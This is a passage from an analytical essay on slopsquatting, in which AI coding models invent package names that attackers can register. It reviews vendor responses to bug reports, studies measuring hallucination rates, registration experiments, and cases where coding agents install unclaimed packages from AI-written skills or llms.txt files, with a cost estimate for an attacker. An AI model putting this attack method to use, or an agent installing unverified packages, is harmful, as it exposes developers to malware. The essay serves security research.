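Either way, a place in ATLAS doesn't make something a vulnerability. The catalog lists techniques, and one of them is reading academic journals to find out how a target's AI works. Nobody would want the journals to fix that. MITRE also includes cases where the people responsible for the software deny that it has a flaw:

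- Attackers exploited exposed installations of Ray, a framework for running AI workloads, for at least seven months. Its maintainer, Anyscale, still disputes the CVE, because it considers the lack of authentication a design decision.
- Researchers at Lumia Security showed that they could steal login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop apps. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local. Microsoft replied that it did not bypass a security boundary. OpenAI also closed it as informational and said that the behavior was Microsoft's to patch.

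A vendor can therefore accept everything MITRE writes about invented names and still refuse the bug report.

OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications describes a scenario in which attackers register hallucinated package names, but places it under "Misinformation" and gives prompt injection its own entry. Critics can cite the attack's inclusion on a security list, while vendors can cite the heading it appears under.

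In the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* labels that attack an "AI incident" and treats the harm as "realized". HalluSquatting extends slopsquatting to other resources that coding agents fetch. I would give this label almost no weight as evidence that anyone came to harm. The entry identifies no victim and describes an attack that researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit had revealed. An AI system generated the reasoning behind the label, and the OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

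### The registry, the developer or the agent

People can accept that the weakness is real and still deny that the model's maker should fix it. Nesbitt argues for looking at the registries, though without putting all the blame on them. The package system's security rested on the assumption that developers knew which package they wanted.

Registries can change such rules. Nesbitt gives the example of Clojars, the main registry for Clojure. It used to let anyone register almost any name without verification, but has since become stricter. Registries also hold logs of failed requests, which could help them spot slopsquatting attempts.

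However, a registry doesn't produce the false name and usually can't tell that a model did, since a new package with an unfamiliar name is normally legitimate. When dependency confusion raised the same issue, Packagist held the companies that used its registry responsible, and Microsoft wrote that the flaw couldn't be fixed in the repositories. Those responses don't settle who should fix slopsquatting. In that case the installer has no correct private package to choose instead, so configuring it better would help less.

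The argument for holding developers responsible is that they run the command and own the machine. CNCF labels dependency confusion "Negligence", which reflects a similar attitude. Nesbitt also advises developers to check that a suggested package exists and is legitimate before they install it.

Checking that a package is legitimate matters more than checking that it exists. Once an attacker has registered the invented name, the package does exist, and a developer who only checks that it is on PyPI will be reassured. Checking legitimacy takes more judgment, which a beginner asking an AI for help may not have.

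Nesbitt also explains why the older division of responsibility fits less well now. A developer who types an import statement, the line that loads a package into a program, is asserting that they know which package they want. When a model writes the line, nobody has asserted that. The developer may never have heard of the package, and the model may have reproduced its name correctly or made it up.

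The remaining place for a fix is between the model's answer and the installer. Liu and colleagues argue that coding agents now make software supply chain decisions themselves, because they choose libraries, edit the files that list a project's packages and write install commands. Li and Gao propose a checking layer between the model and the developer that would flag problematic components. Microsoft's advice to reconfigure "installation tools and workflows" to prevent dependency confusion seems to apply to coding agents too.

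MITRE's data weakly support the same conclusion. The *Discover LLM Hallucinations* page on PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes MITRE's ATLAS, lists four defenses against the search for invented names: filters on the model's output, instructions to the model, training, and limits on the number of queries. The companies that build or run the AI system would have to apply all four. PromptRiskDB lists no defenses for the later step of registering a name, though this may only mean that nobody has added any yet.

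Assigning the flaw to the agent is the most convincing of these alternatives, but it helps AI vendors less when they also make the agent. If an independent company builds an agent on someone else's model, the report could reasonably go to that company instead of the model's maker. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell coding agents as well as models. If one of their agents installs an invented package without checking it, the vendor can say that the model is not at fault, but it still has to fix the agent.

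## How often and how predictably models invent package names

Since 2024, researchers have tested how often models invent package names by asking them thousands of programming questions and checking whether the packages in the answers exist. Some invented names recur very consistently when researchers ask again, while others appear once and don't come back in ten more tries.

### How to tell that a package is invented

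Getting the right package name out of a model's answer is harder than looking it up on a registry, because programs load modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For instance, a Python program that uses the image package Pillow contains the line `import PIL`. The line is correct, but a researcher who reads `PIL` as a package name will look up the wrong name.

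Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, the study that most later work builds on, avoided import lines for this reason. They collected package names in three other ways:

1. They took the name from any `pip install` or `npm install` command that the model wrote of its own accord. Such commands turned up in about 7% of the output.
2. They gave the model's code back to the same model and asked which packages it needed.
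3. They gave the model the original question again and asked which packages would help to solve it.

The researchers compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024, and counted any name missing from the lists as invented. They counted an invented name as real if somebody had registered it by that date, so in this respect their figures are too low.

Asking outright for packages doesn't seem to have inflated the results for OpenAI's models, though it could have, since it gives a model extra chances to make one up. In Python, the install commands that those models wrote unprompted contained invented names about as often as the rest of their output, and in JavaScript they contained them more often.

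### The 2024 baseline

In work presented at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow. Llama 2, an older open model, wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

The models produced 576,000 code samples and named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open models invented 21.7%. The smallest CodeLlama model did worst, inventing 26% of its Python packages and 36% of its JavaScript packages.

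Those 440,445 mentions contained 205,474 different names, so each name appeared about twice on average. Even if most of the names were random, a small group could still recur often. To check, the researchers picked 500 Python questions that had already led to an invented name and asked each one ten more times with each of four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

Across ten repeat runs of the same question, 43% of invented names came back every time, 39% never came back, and 18% came back in some runs. So a model typically either repeats an invented name reliably or rarely produces it again.

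The sample overrepresents names that a model produces repeatedly, because a name that appears once in a hundred tries would rarely have been included. It is still the right sample for judging bug reports, since a report also starts with a name that somebody has already seen.

The sampling settings are a bigger concern. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In the main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues had open models write code at a temperature of 0.7, which is fairly ordinary, but name packages at 0.01, which removes nearly all variation. If the repeat test used the same settings, they caused some of the perfect repetition, and a chatbot at normal settings would probably repeat itself less consistently.

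Spracklen and colleagues found that lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the number of invented package names but did not eliminate them. Preventing the models from choosing unlikely words did not help.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) set eight small open models to always pick the most probable next word fragment. On average, the models still invented 25.6% of the packages they named, compared with 29.7% under ordinary sampling. The exact size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper gives two of the models identical rates under both settings in all four languages tested, which looks like a mistake. But if a model invents names even when it always picks the most probable fragment, those names come from what it has learned and not just from random sampling.

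Models were much more likely to repeat their own invented names than to invent the same names as other models. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output. An attacker who studied CodeLlama would therefore have learned little about most of the names GPT-4 invents.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov replicated the study by asking five newer models the same questions, once per model, and collected 199,840 answers. For each model, Churilov reports the share of package references that point to nonexistent packages (the mention-level rate) and the share of answers that contain at least one such reference (the generation-level rate).

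| Model | Invented, % of mentions | Answers with an invented name, % | Python, % of mentions | JavaScript, % of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of package mentions that were invented but the lowest share of answers containing an invented package. It received 39,969 questions, and its answers mentioned packages about 19,600 times. Of those mentions, 982 (5.0%) were invented. Some answers contained more than one, so only about 860 answers (2.2%) were affected.

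Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned invented packages far more often, 1,625 times, but it mentioned packages about 34,100 times in total, so invented names made up 4.8% of its package mentions. About 1,355 of its answers, or 3.4%, contained an invented name.

Refusals explain much of the reversal. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. If we exclude such answers for every model, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rises to about 3.1%, the middle of the five, and Claude Haiku 4.5 becomes the best by both measures. Churilov counts empty answers and answers that just read "none" as refusals, so some may have been sensible replies to questions that needed no code.

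A developer deciding whether to trust a suggested package needs the mention-level rate, while a vendor estimating how many users will see an invented name needs the generation-level rate, which is between one answer in 47 and one in 30.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, but the rate of invented packages fell only in JavaScript. OpenAI's three 2024 models invented 4.0% to 8.7% of their JavaScript packages, and the five newer models invented 1.7% to 2.9%. In Python, the range went from 3.6–5.8% to 4.4–6.0%, so Python now has the higher rate.

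Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's simpler naming conventions better than Python's mixture of styles, but has not tested this. Churilov extracted package names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists, so a difference of about a percentage point between the two studies means little.

The gap between open and commercial models has also closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the one large open model in the study. It invented 4.8% of its package names, whereas the open models of 2024 averaged 21.7%.

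### Why the published figures fell

The rates above come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026. The first three versions gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and reported 127 names that all five models invented. News coverage had already repeated those figures. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), an article published in Taiwan a month before the correction, quotes both the range and the count of 127.

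The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which were out of date when the models answered in April 2026. They also counted import lines as package names, the error that Spracklen and colleagues had warned about. For the new version, Churilov looked up every name on the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name registered after the answer still counts as invented.

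The invented mentions attributed to Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The 296 that Churilov removed were as follows:

- 189 were correct import lines for real packages whose modules have a different name.
- 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept, for example because they contained spaces.
- 11 were names whose status Churilov could not establish.
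- One was a spelling variant of a real package.

The count of 127 shared names also did not match Churilov's own data. Applying the old method to the stored answers gave 139 names, and 104 of them remained after the new checks. Of the 35 removed, 26 had come only from correct import lines.

The corrections lowered each model's rate by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models is only 1.4 points. The ranking by mentions stayed the same, but it could easily have changed with gaps this small. Roughly four-fifths of the mentions originally counted as invented were in fact invented, so the problem remained after the corrections.

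Other studies have the same problem. Djire and colleagues point out that modules that come with a language, such as Python's `math`, are not on any registry, so a careless check counts them as invented. In their tests, this error inflated the rate of invented names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for this error and found no sign of it in the earlier versions.

The measured rate of invented package names depends on the method, even for the same model. Spracklen and colleagues found that 16.6% of the Python packages named by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open model, were invented, while Djire and colleagues found 12.6%. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 11.6% with another set of questions. A percentage for how often a model invents packages therefore means little without the questions and counting rules used to produce it.

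### Names that every model invents

The 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented are the best evidence that attackers can predict which names current models will invent. These universal names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study but account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each came up 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two times for each of the other names.

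The 2026 results also contain the long list of rare names that made the 2024 results look like noise, but a short list of 104 names accounts for about two in five of the invented mentions. An attacker who could register all 104 would catch those mentions, whichever of the five models the developer used.

An attacker could register only 12 of the 16 universal npm names, because the other four are in Ember's namespace. Those four account for 148 of the 209 mentions. The 12 available names came up only 61 times in almost 200,000 answers.

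Nearly all the remaining danger is on PyPI, where 88 universal names account for 2,490 mentions. It is unclear how many of these names an attacker could register. PyPI's security team found that outsiders could register 41 names on the older, longer list, but it did not tell Churilov which ones. If the frequently mentioned names are mostly blocked, the attacker's share would be much smaller than 42%.

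Of the 104 universal names, 54 are a single character away from a registered package. In 2024, only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and almost half were at least six characters away. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 figures cover all invented Python names, not just the universal ones. It still seems likely that the names models agree on are mostly slight distortions of real packages, while the rare ones resemble real packages less.

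Churilov offers two explanations for why models from different companies invent the same package names. The models learn from much the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name. They also extend naming patterns too far, as they do with Ember's modules. If either explanation is right, a company that improves its own model will not stop other companies' models from inventing these names.

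The test questions could also be part of the reason. Some of the questions Llama 2 wrote ask for a particular library by name, and if that name is slightly wrong, all five models may repeat it. Consistent with this, Llama 2's questions led to invented packages about twice as often as the Stack Overflow questions did. Churilov thinks Llama 2's questions are less like the models' training data, which would also raise the rate.

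On average, a pair of models shared 22% of the distinct package names that either of them invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%, and Churilov could not tell whether this came from common training data or similar habits.

### Small local models

Many developers run smaller models on their own machines, for privacy or to save money, and those models invent packages far more often than larger ones. Djire and colleagues tested eight small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They asked each model to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate, with 16.1% of its recommendations invented, and the smallest Qwen model had the highest, at 47.9%. Within each model family, the larger version's rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's.

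A few very bad answers can raise such figures substantially. When the smallest Qwen model recommended Rust packages, 63% of all the names it gave were invented, but the average rate per question was only 40%. The overall rate was higher because the model sometimes produced long lists in which most of the names were invented.

All eight models belong to families that were already old in 2026, so the results apply to models people still run on modest hardware, not to the best small models available. The gap between open and commercial models has been closing, but not for these eight.

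*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small student study, tested how much the type of request matters. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 Python requests for Llama 3.1 8B and used a detector to flag suspicious packages. On routine data engineering tasks, the model never ended up with a flagged package after a retry, but on requests designed to bait it into inventing something, it did 73% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version failed on about 84% of the requests that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed, though not necessarily with the same names.

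Their overall figure of 21.7% flagged packages is less reliable. Half of the flagged names exist on PyPI. The most common, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the 179 flags and probably came from the correct import line for Pillow. At least 54 flags were for names of this kind, and without them the rate would be about 15%. Over a third of the requests were also adversarial, so even the lower figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

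### Rust and requests for fictional packages

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) gave 2,794 Rust programming tasks to models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates of invented package names were similar across models and hardly changed with the settings. This conflicts with Djire and colleagues, who found rates from 18.5% to 63% among small models in Rust. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues looked for package references inside code, whereas Djire and colleagues asked for recommendations.

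Naming a package in Rust code does not download it, because the developer must also list it in a separate project file. An invented name in Rust code is therefore a weaker warning sign than one in a Python install command.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) includes the newest models with any published measurement. It tested 17 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on impossible requests, many of which asked for a package that does not exist. When the user named a plausible fictional package, the models went along with it 94% of the time. The largest model did so for all 22 fictional JavaScript and Rust packages.

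This suggests that models are bad at catching an error that is already in the prompt, though it doesn't measure how often they invent names, since the user supplied the name. If a developer gets an invented name from one model and asks another to write code with it, the second model will probably give confident instructions, including the install command.

Dasu and colleagues also found that the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in results, and the choice of model only 15%. Of their 270 requests, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Like the universal names, this suggests that finding the right questions matters more to an attacker than knowing which model the victim uses.

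### What the tests leave out

The models Churilov tested answered once, without tools. A coding agent that searches the web or a registry before it answers may do better. GPT-5.4-mini also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum to save money, and it might have invented fewer names with more reasoning.

The rates are probably too low because the questions date from early 2024 or before. Spracklen and colleagues published the questions in January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. The set also contains nothing about libraries that have become popular since early 2024, and all 16 models in the 2024 study invented more names on recent topics. The 2026 models still did worse on the questions from 2023 than on the older ones, even though 2023 was no longer recent for them. Topics with less written about them may stay harder.

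Churilov's method also misses some names because it reads only the first package in a `pip install` command and ignores other ways of listing packages. It wrongly counts some correct import lines for rarer packages as inventions because its table matching modules to packages covers only about 1,157 modules.

No one seems to have published a rate for commercial models released since the spring of 2026. These models are much more capable and may well invent fewer names. But the Python figures hardly changed between 2024 and early 2026, while coding ability improved enormously, so better coding alone is not good evidence that the problem has gone away.

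### Can a reviewer reproduce an invented name?

The vendors are right that models rarely give the same answer twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found that at a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. GPT-4o-mini's answers varied even at a temperature of zero.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes repeated tests of 14 commercial deployments, including a recent Claude model. None returned the same output each time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one judgment, not just the wording.

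But a report about an invented package concerns one short string, and the reviewer can ignore everything around it. An invented package is also easier to check than most other kinds of false answer, because the reviewer doesn't need to judge whether it is false. As Liu, Liu and colleagues argue, a registry holds a finite list of names, so a lookup settles whether a package exists.

The ten-repeat test gives a rough idea of what the reviewer would find. Asked once more, the four models of 2024 would have repeated the reported name about half the time. Over ten tries, the name would have appeared at least once in 61% of cases. If a name appears in all ten tries, its true rate is very probably above 74%, more than the 50% that OpenAI requires for prompt injection. The true rate could still be as high as 26% if the name never appears in ten tries.

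This evidence is weaker for current products than for the models of 2024. Churilov asked each question only once, so the study shows that different models invent the same names, but not how often one model repeats a name. It also did not compare its names with those from 2024, so it does not show how long a name keeps appearing as vendors replace their models. This matters because Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version, and a name reported in spring may no longer appear by autumn.

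Most invented package names can be reproduced, so vendors would be wrong to refuse all reports of them as irreproducible. A large minority cannot be reproduced, and a vendor can identify these with repeated scripted runs. A fair rule would ask the reporter for a measured rate on a named model version, and reject the report if the vendor's own runs produced a far lower rate.

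## Do attackers register invented names, and does anyone install them?

People have registered a small share of the package names that models invent, and at least one of the resulting packages carried malware. Developers and coding agents have also downloaded harmless packages that researchers planted under invented names. But as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a confirmed case in which a model invented a name, an attacker registered it, and someone who followed the model's advice lost data or money.

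These grades of evidence are easy to confuse because a researcher's empty package and a criminal's malicious one produce the same kind of download count.

### How many invented names people register

The best figures exist because Churilov published a list of invented names by mistake. The list contained the names that all five models had invented, and Churilov sent it privately to PyPI's security team and Socket on April 29, 2026. The next day, Churilov put it in a public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. Almost all of the study's other invented names remained unpublished, so Churilov could check whether publishing a name makes anyone more likely to register it.

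Churilov preregistered this experiment, writing down the analysis before looking at the results. The main test compared 87 published names with 101 unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented, grouped by length and by how often the models produced them. By November, two of the unpublished names and none of the published ones had been registered.

So publication had no visible effect, but the test was weak. The 95% confidence interval includes an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points among published names, which would more than triple the registration rate of about 1% for invented names. Churilov calculated that a study this small could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 10.5%.

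Perhaps few people saw the list. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository. An attacker could also find the unpublished names by prompting the models. The result is therefore weak evidence that researchers can safely publish such lists.

The overall count is more useful. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. This is what they contained:

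- 22 are ordinary published packages whose files Churilov did not inspect.
- One carried malware, and npm removed it.
- One is an empty placeholder whose publisher says it reserves the name.
- One, the only published name that anyone registered, has a file describing the package but no code.

The study has no baseline for judging whether 1.1% is high, because Churilov did not measure how often people register equally plausible names that no model invents. Models tend to invent names that sound like useful packages, and people who write useful packages choose similar names. Some developers presumably ask a model to name their project, which could produce a match without any attacker.

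The count could also be too low, because it starts with names that were still free in April 2026, almost three years after Lanyado's first warning. Churilov removed 161 names from the original list because their packages already existed when the models answered. Most of those packages are probably legitimate, but if a slopsquatter had registered a name in 2025, Churilov would have removed that name too.

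### Why a registration does not prove intent

A package can have a misleading name for innocent reasons. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDFs when the right package is `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package formats text tables, and its last release was in November 2012, long before anyone could have planned to exploit a language model.

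Researchers and defenders also register names, sometimes with code that behaves like malware. The description of one npm package published in June 2026 called it a "Placeholder reservation" and said that a company should register the name. When installed, the package sent the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. OSV's *Malicious code in @0xlr/clerk-auth (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, classifies it as an attempt at dependency confusion. The publisher could have been a thief using the description as cover, or a bounty hunter who went too far.

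According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, bounty hunters accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages that entered the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025. A malware record therefore does not prove that a criminal published the package.

Churilov found a malicious package under an invented name, but this doesn't show why the attacker chose that name. Many universal names are one character away from the name of a registered package, so an ordinary typosquatter could pick one without consulting a model.

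### Malware under names that models suggest

Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. These names are separate from the 25 new registrations because the malicious packages were older than the models' answers.

This could have happened in at least three ways. Attackers may have asked earlier models for names, which is the only one of the three that would make these packages slopsquatting. Typosquatters and models may have arrived at the same distortions of real names. The models may also have learned the malicious names from their training data, since security companies publish long lists of them.

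The npm registry has put its own placeholder under each of the 13 npm names, so an outsider can't claim them and a user who follows the model gets a harmless package. Churilov calls names like these natural targets because models still suggest them, but that seems too strong for the 13 on npm. The ten PyPI packages are gone. Somebody could register those names again unless PyPI blocks them, and Churilov does not report whether it does.

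The npm package `unused-imports` shows how hard these cases are to classify. Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, describes it in *What is Slopsquatting?* as confirmed malware and "potentially an intentional slopsquatting attack". The package a developer wants is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, which finds code that a program loads but never uses. Either a model or a person could easily drop the first part of that name.

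In early February 2026, people and machines were still downloading `unused-imports` 233 times a week. Durnas suggests that some of these downloads came from AI recommendations, some from dependency chains, and some from old documentation or forum answers. Aikido thinks slopsquatting is happening but says it "can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". The link between this package and hallucination is therefore a guess. npm has since put the name under a security hold, so new downloads fetch a placeholder.

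The largest suspected case is also uncertain. In August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846, published in small batches from many accounts. The malware stole data and gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The infection started if a developer loaded the package in their own program, as the instructions said to, so npm's new default of skipping install scripts would not have stopped it.

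The evidence for slopsquatting is weaker than the headline suggests. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware as saying only that the names "appear" to be either AI slopsquatting or randomly generated typosquatting. Churilov's data give some reason to doubt that they were slopsquatting. By November, people had registered only three of the 536 invented npm names in the study, and only one of those had a malware record. A campaign that took more than 800 names from models' answers would probably have included more of the study's names, although Churilov's questions were old and may have missed the subjects this attacker preferred.

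### The empty package that thousands downloaded

Researchers can avoid the problem of intent by registering a name themselves and watching who installs the package. Lanyado did this with `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had a command-line tool with that name but distributed it in a package named `huggingface_hub`. Models repeatedly gave people the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no such package.

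Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name `huggingface-cli` and a control package named `blabladsa123`. Automated scanners download almost every new package, and nobody would install the control on purpose, so its downloads gave an estimate of scanner traffic. In three months, `huggingface-cli` received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024.

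Lanyado also searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. The clearest example was Alibaba, whose installation instructions for the research project GraphTranslator included the false command. A news report in the AI Incident Database confirms that the command was still there at publication. Alibaba later removed it.

The download figures overstate the number of potential victims for several reasons:

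1. They count downloads, not people. A build system that reinstalls its packages every hour would download this one 2,160 times in 90 days, so 14 such systems could account for all 30,000.
2. The control corrects for scanners only if they treated both packages alike. Some may have paid more attention to a package that seemed to come from a well-known company.
3. Some people probably never consulted a model. The tool's real name was `huggingface-cli`, so a developer could reasonably guess that the package had the same name. The DeepLearning.AI article says it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code, bad advice on forums or user error.

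Even so, if only 1% of the downloads came from separate developers' machines, the package reached 300 machines through a single name that was free to register. The case is strong evidence that people install packages under such names without checking them, but weaker evidence that AI suggested the names to them.

### A hallucination that spread by copying

The link to AI is clearer in a case from January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who is also at Aikido, describes searching npm and GitHub for npx commands that named packages nobody had published. The npx tool downloads and runs an npm package in one step. One of the unpublished names, `react-codeshift`, appeared repeatedly. It combines the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, which both rewrite code automatically.

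Eriksen traced the name to a single change in a GitHub repository on October 17, 2025. Somebody had added 47 AI-written skills, apparently without reviewing them, and at least two included instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift`. By the time Eriksen claimed the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

Nearly all of the repositories were copies of the original, so that number is less significant than it seems. About 100 kept the file in the same place, and one person had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. A Japanese translation also kept the invented command.

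The harmless package that Eriksen uploaded had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Unclaimed names usually get 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors on the first day and none afterward, so Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only 12 downloads, and the count doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. Eriksen says that nobody was hacked.

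This case matters more for how the name spread than for how many people installed it. Once the invented name was in a skill, a later model could use it by following the skill's instructions, without hallucinating. An attacker could also have found the name by searching GitHub for broken commands, without querying a model.

### Unclaimed names in companies' own documentation

In August 2026, the security researcher Alon Hertz reported a related problem in companies' official documentation. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to the site for AI systems. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) reports that Hertz collected 8,565 of these files from 6,214 live domains, and that their setup instructions contained more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that an outsider could claim. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed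 suspicious code* gives 8,265 files and says that 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to unclaimed names.

Hertz registered some of the package names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when they ran. 三村 writes that the first report came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's network, and that a second such company followed within an hour. "A few dozen more" came later, according to TechRadar. Hertz also gave coding agents a task that mentioned only a vendor's name, and some looked up the official documentation by themselves and installed an unclaimed package.

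Nobody has established how much of this comes from hallucination. TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and hallucinated documentation as possible causes, but doesn't say how common each is. Some cases plainly come from stale documentation, since the list includes expired subdomains, which were once working addresses.

Hertz also found a package that somebody else had already planted. Documentation from Clerk, a company that provides login services, referred to a tool by its command name, and npx would look for a package of that name if the tool was not already on the machine. An outsider had registered the name on npm with code that sent out information about the machine. Clerk has since corrected the package name in its instructions. As with `huggingface-cli`, the mistake was to confuse a command with its package, and a person may well have made it.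 三村 describes the planted code as malicious, but Lanyado's harmless package from 2023 also sent back details of the machine, so another researcher could have planted this one.

The llms.txt finding is strong evidence about whether agents install such packages, but only weak evidence about whether models invent the names. The agents in Hertz's tests copied the names correctly from an official source, as a model that never hallucinated would have done.

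### The average risk, and the risk from a chosen name

Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model's answer points to malware. It requires three assumptions:

- 3% of answers contain an invented name, which is within the range for Churilov's five models.
- Somebody has registered 1.1% of those names, as in the experiment.
- 4% of the registered packages are malicious, because one of the 25 had a malware record.

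Multiplying these gives 0.03 × 0.011 × 0.04, or about 0.000013. A model would therefore recommend malware in roughly one of every 76,000 such answers, or about 130 times in ten million.

The last assumption is the weakest, because nobody has published an inspection of 22 of the 25 packages. If all 22 were malicious, the share would be 92% instead of 4%, and the result would be one answer in about 3,300. The estimate also assumes that malware stays available permanently, although registries remove it, and that people ask models the kinds of questions in Churilov's test. It does not measure how many people run the command.

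A small check of real use fits these low numbers. Schipper reviewed a month of personal coding-agent transcripts and found 121 install commands that named 34 different packages. The only package missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished tool. This does not contradict the laboratory results, because even if 4.5% of those names had been invented, about the rate Churilov measured, there would still have been about a one in five chance of finding none.

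The average is misleading because it assumes that attackers pick invented names at random, when they would choose the ones that models produce most often. Churilov found 88 universal names on PyPI, each of which came up about 28 times in 199,840 answers, or once in roughly 7,000. If an attacker put malware under one of these names, it would appear in answers about 11 times as often as the average estimate. With malware under ten of them, about one answer in 700 would include it, more than 100 times the estimate.

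The attacker's only cost is the sweep of the models, about $1,160 by Churilov's estimate. Suppose the models give a million comparable answers a day. The ten names would then appear about 1,400 times a day. If 1% of those appearances lead to an installation and the registry removes the packages after one day, the attacker gets 14 installations at about $83 each. If the packages last a week, the attacker gets about 100 at $12 each. An attacker who stole one key to a company's cloud account could presumably recover the whole sum.

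This calculation depends on the attacker finding ten frequent names that PyPI does not block, which may be difficult. Attackers working this way should also have taken the universal names first, but in the experiment somebody registered only one of the 104 in six months, and that package was empty. Attackers may have easier ways to spread malware, or they may be using names from different questions. The average user's risk therefore looks low at present.

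But the estimate for chosen names is more relevant to a bounty reviewer, who needs to know what a competent attacker could do with a flaw. It suggests that an attack requiring few resources could reach many people if the names are available.

### The search for a confirmed victim

In the published accounts, the closest anyone comes to installing malware under an AI-invented package name is a near miss at the software company Softjourn. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026), published in August 2026, describes how a coding agent recommended a package under an invented name that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. Softjourn requires its engineers to check any package that an AI recommends. The engineer looked at the source, saw a repository only a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account is secondhand,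 but if it is accurate, every step of the attack happened except the installation.

Another possible case is an npm package that OpenSourceMalware calls Events Channel and cites as an example of attackers exploiting names that models hallucinate. It had 168,000 downloads and was still available after someone reported it. This would be a much bigger case than `unused-imports`, but the download total doesn't measure how many people were harmed or how many installed the package because a model suggested it.

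Researchers have demonstrated more than attackers seem to have done. For example, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which researchers showed they could run code through popular AI assistants.

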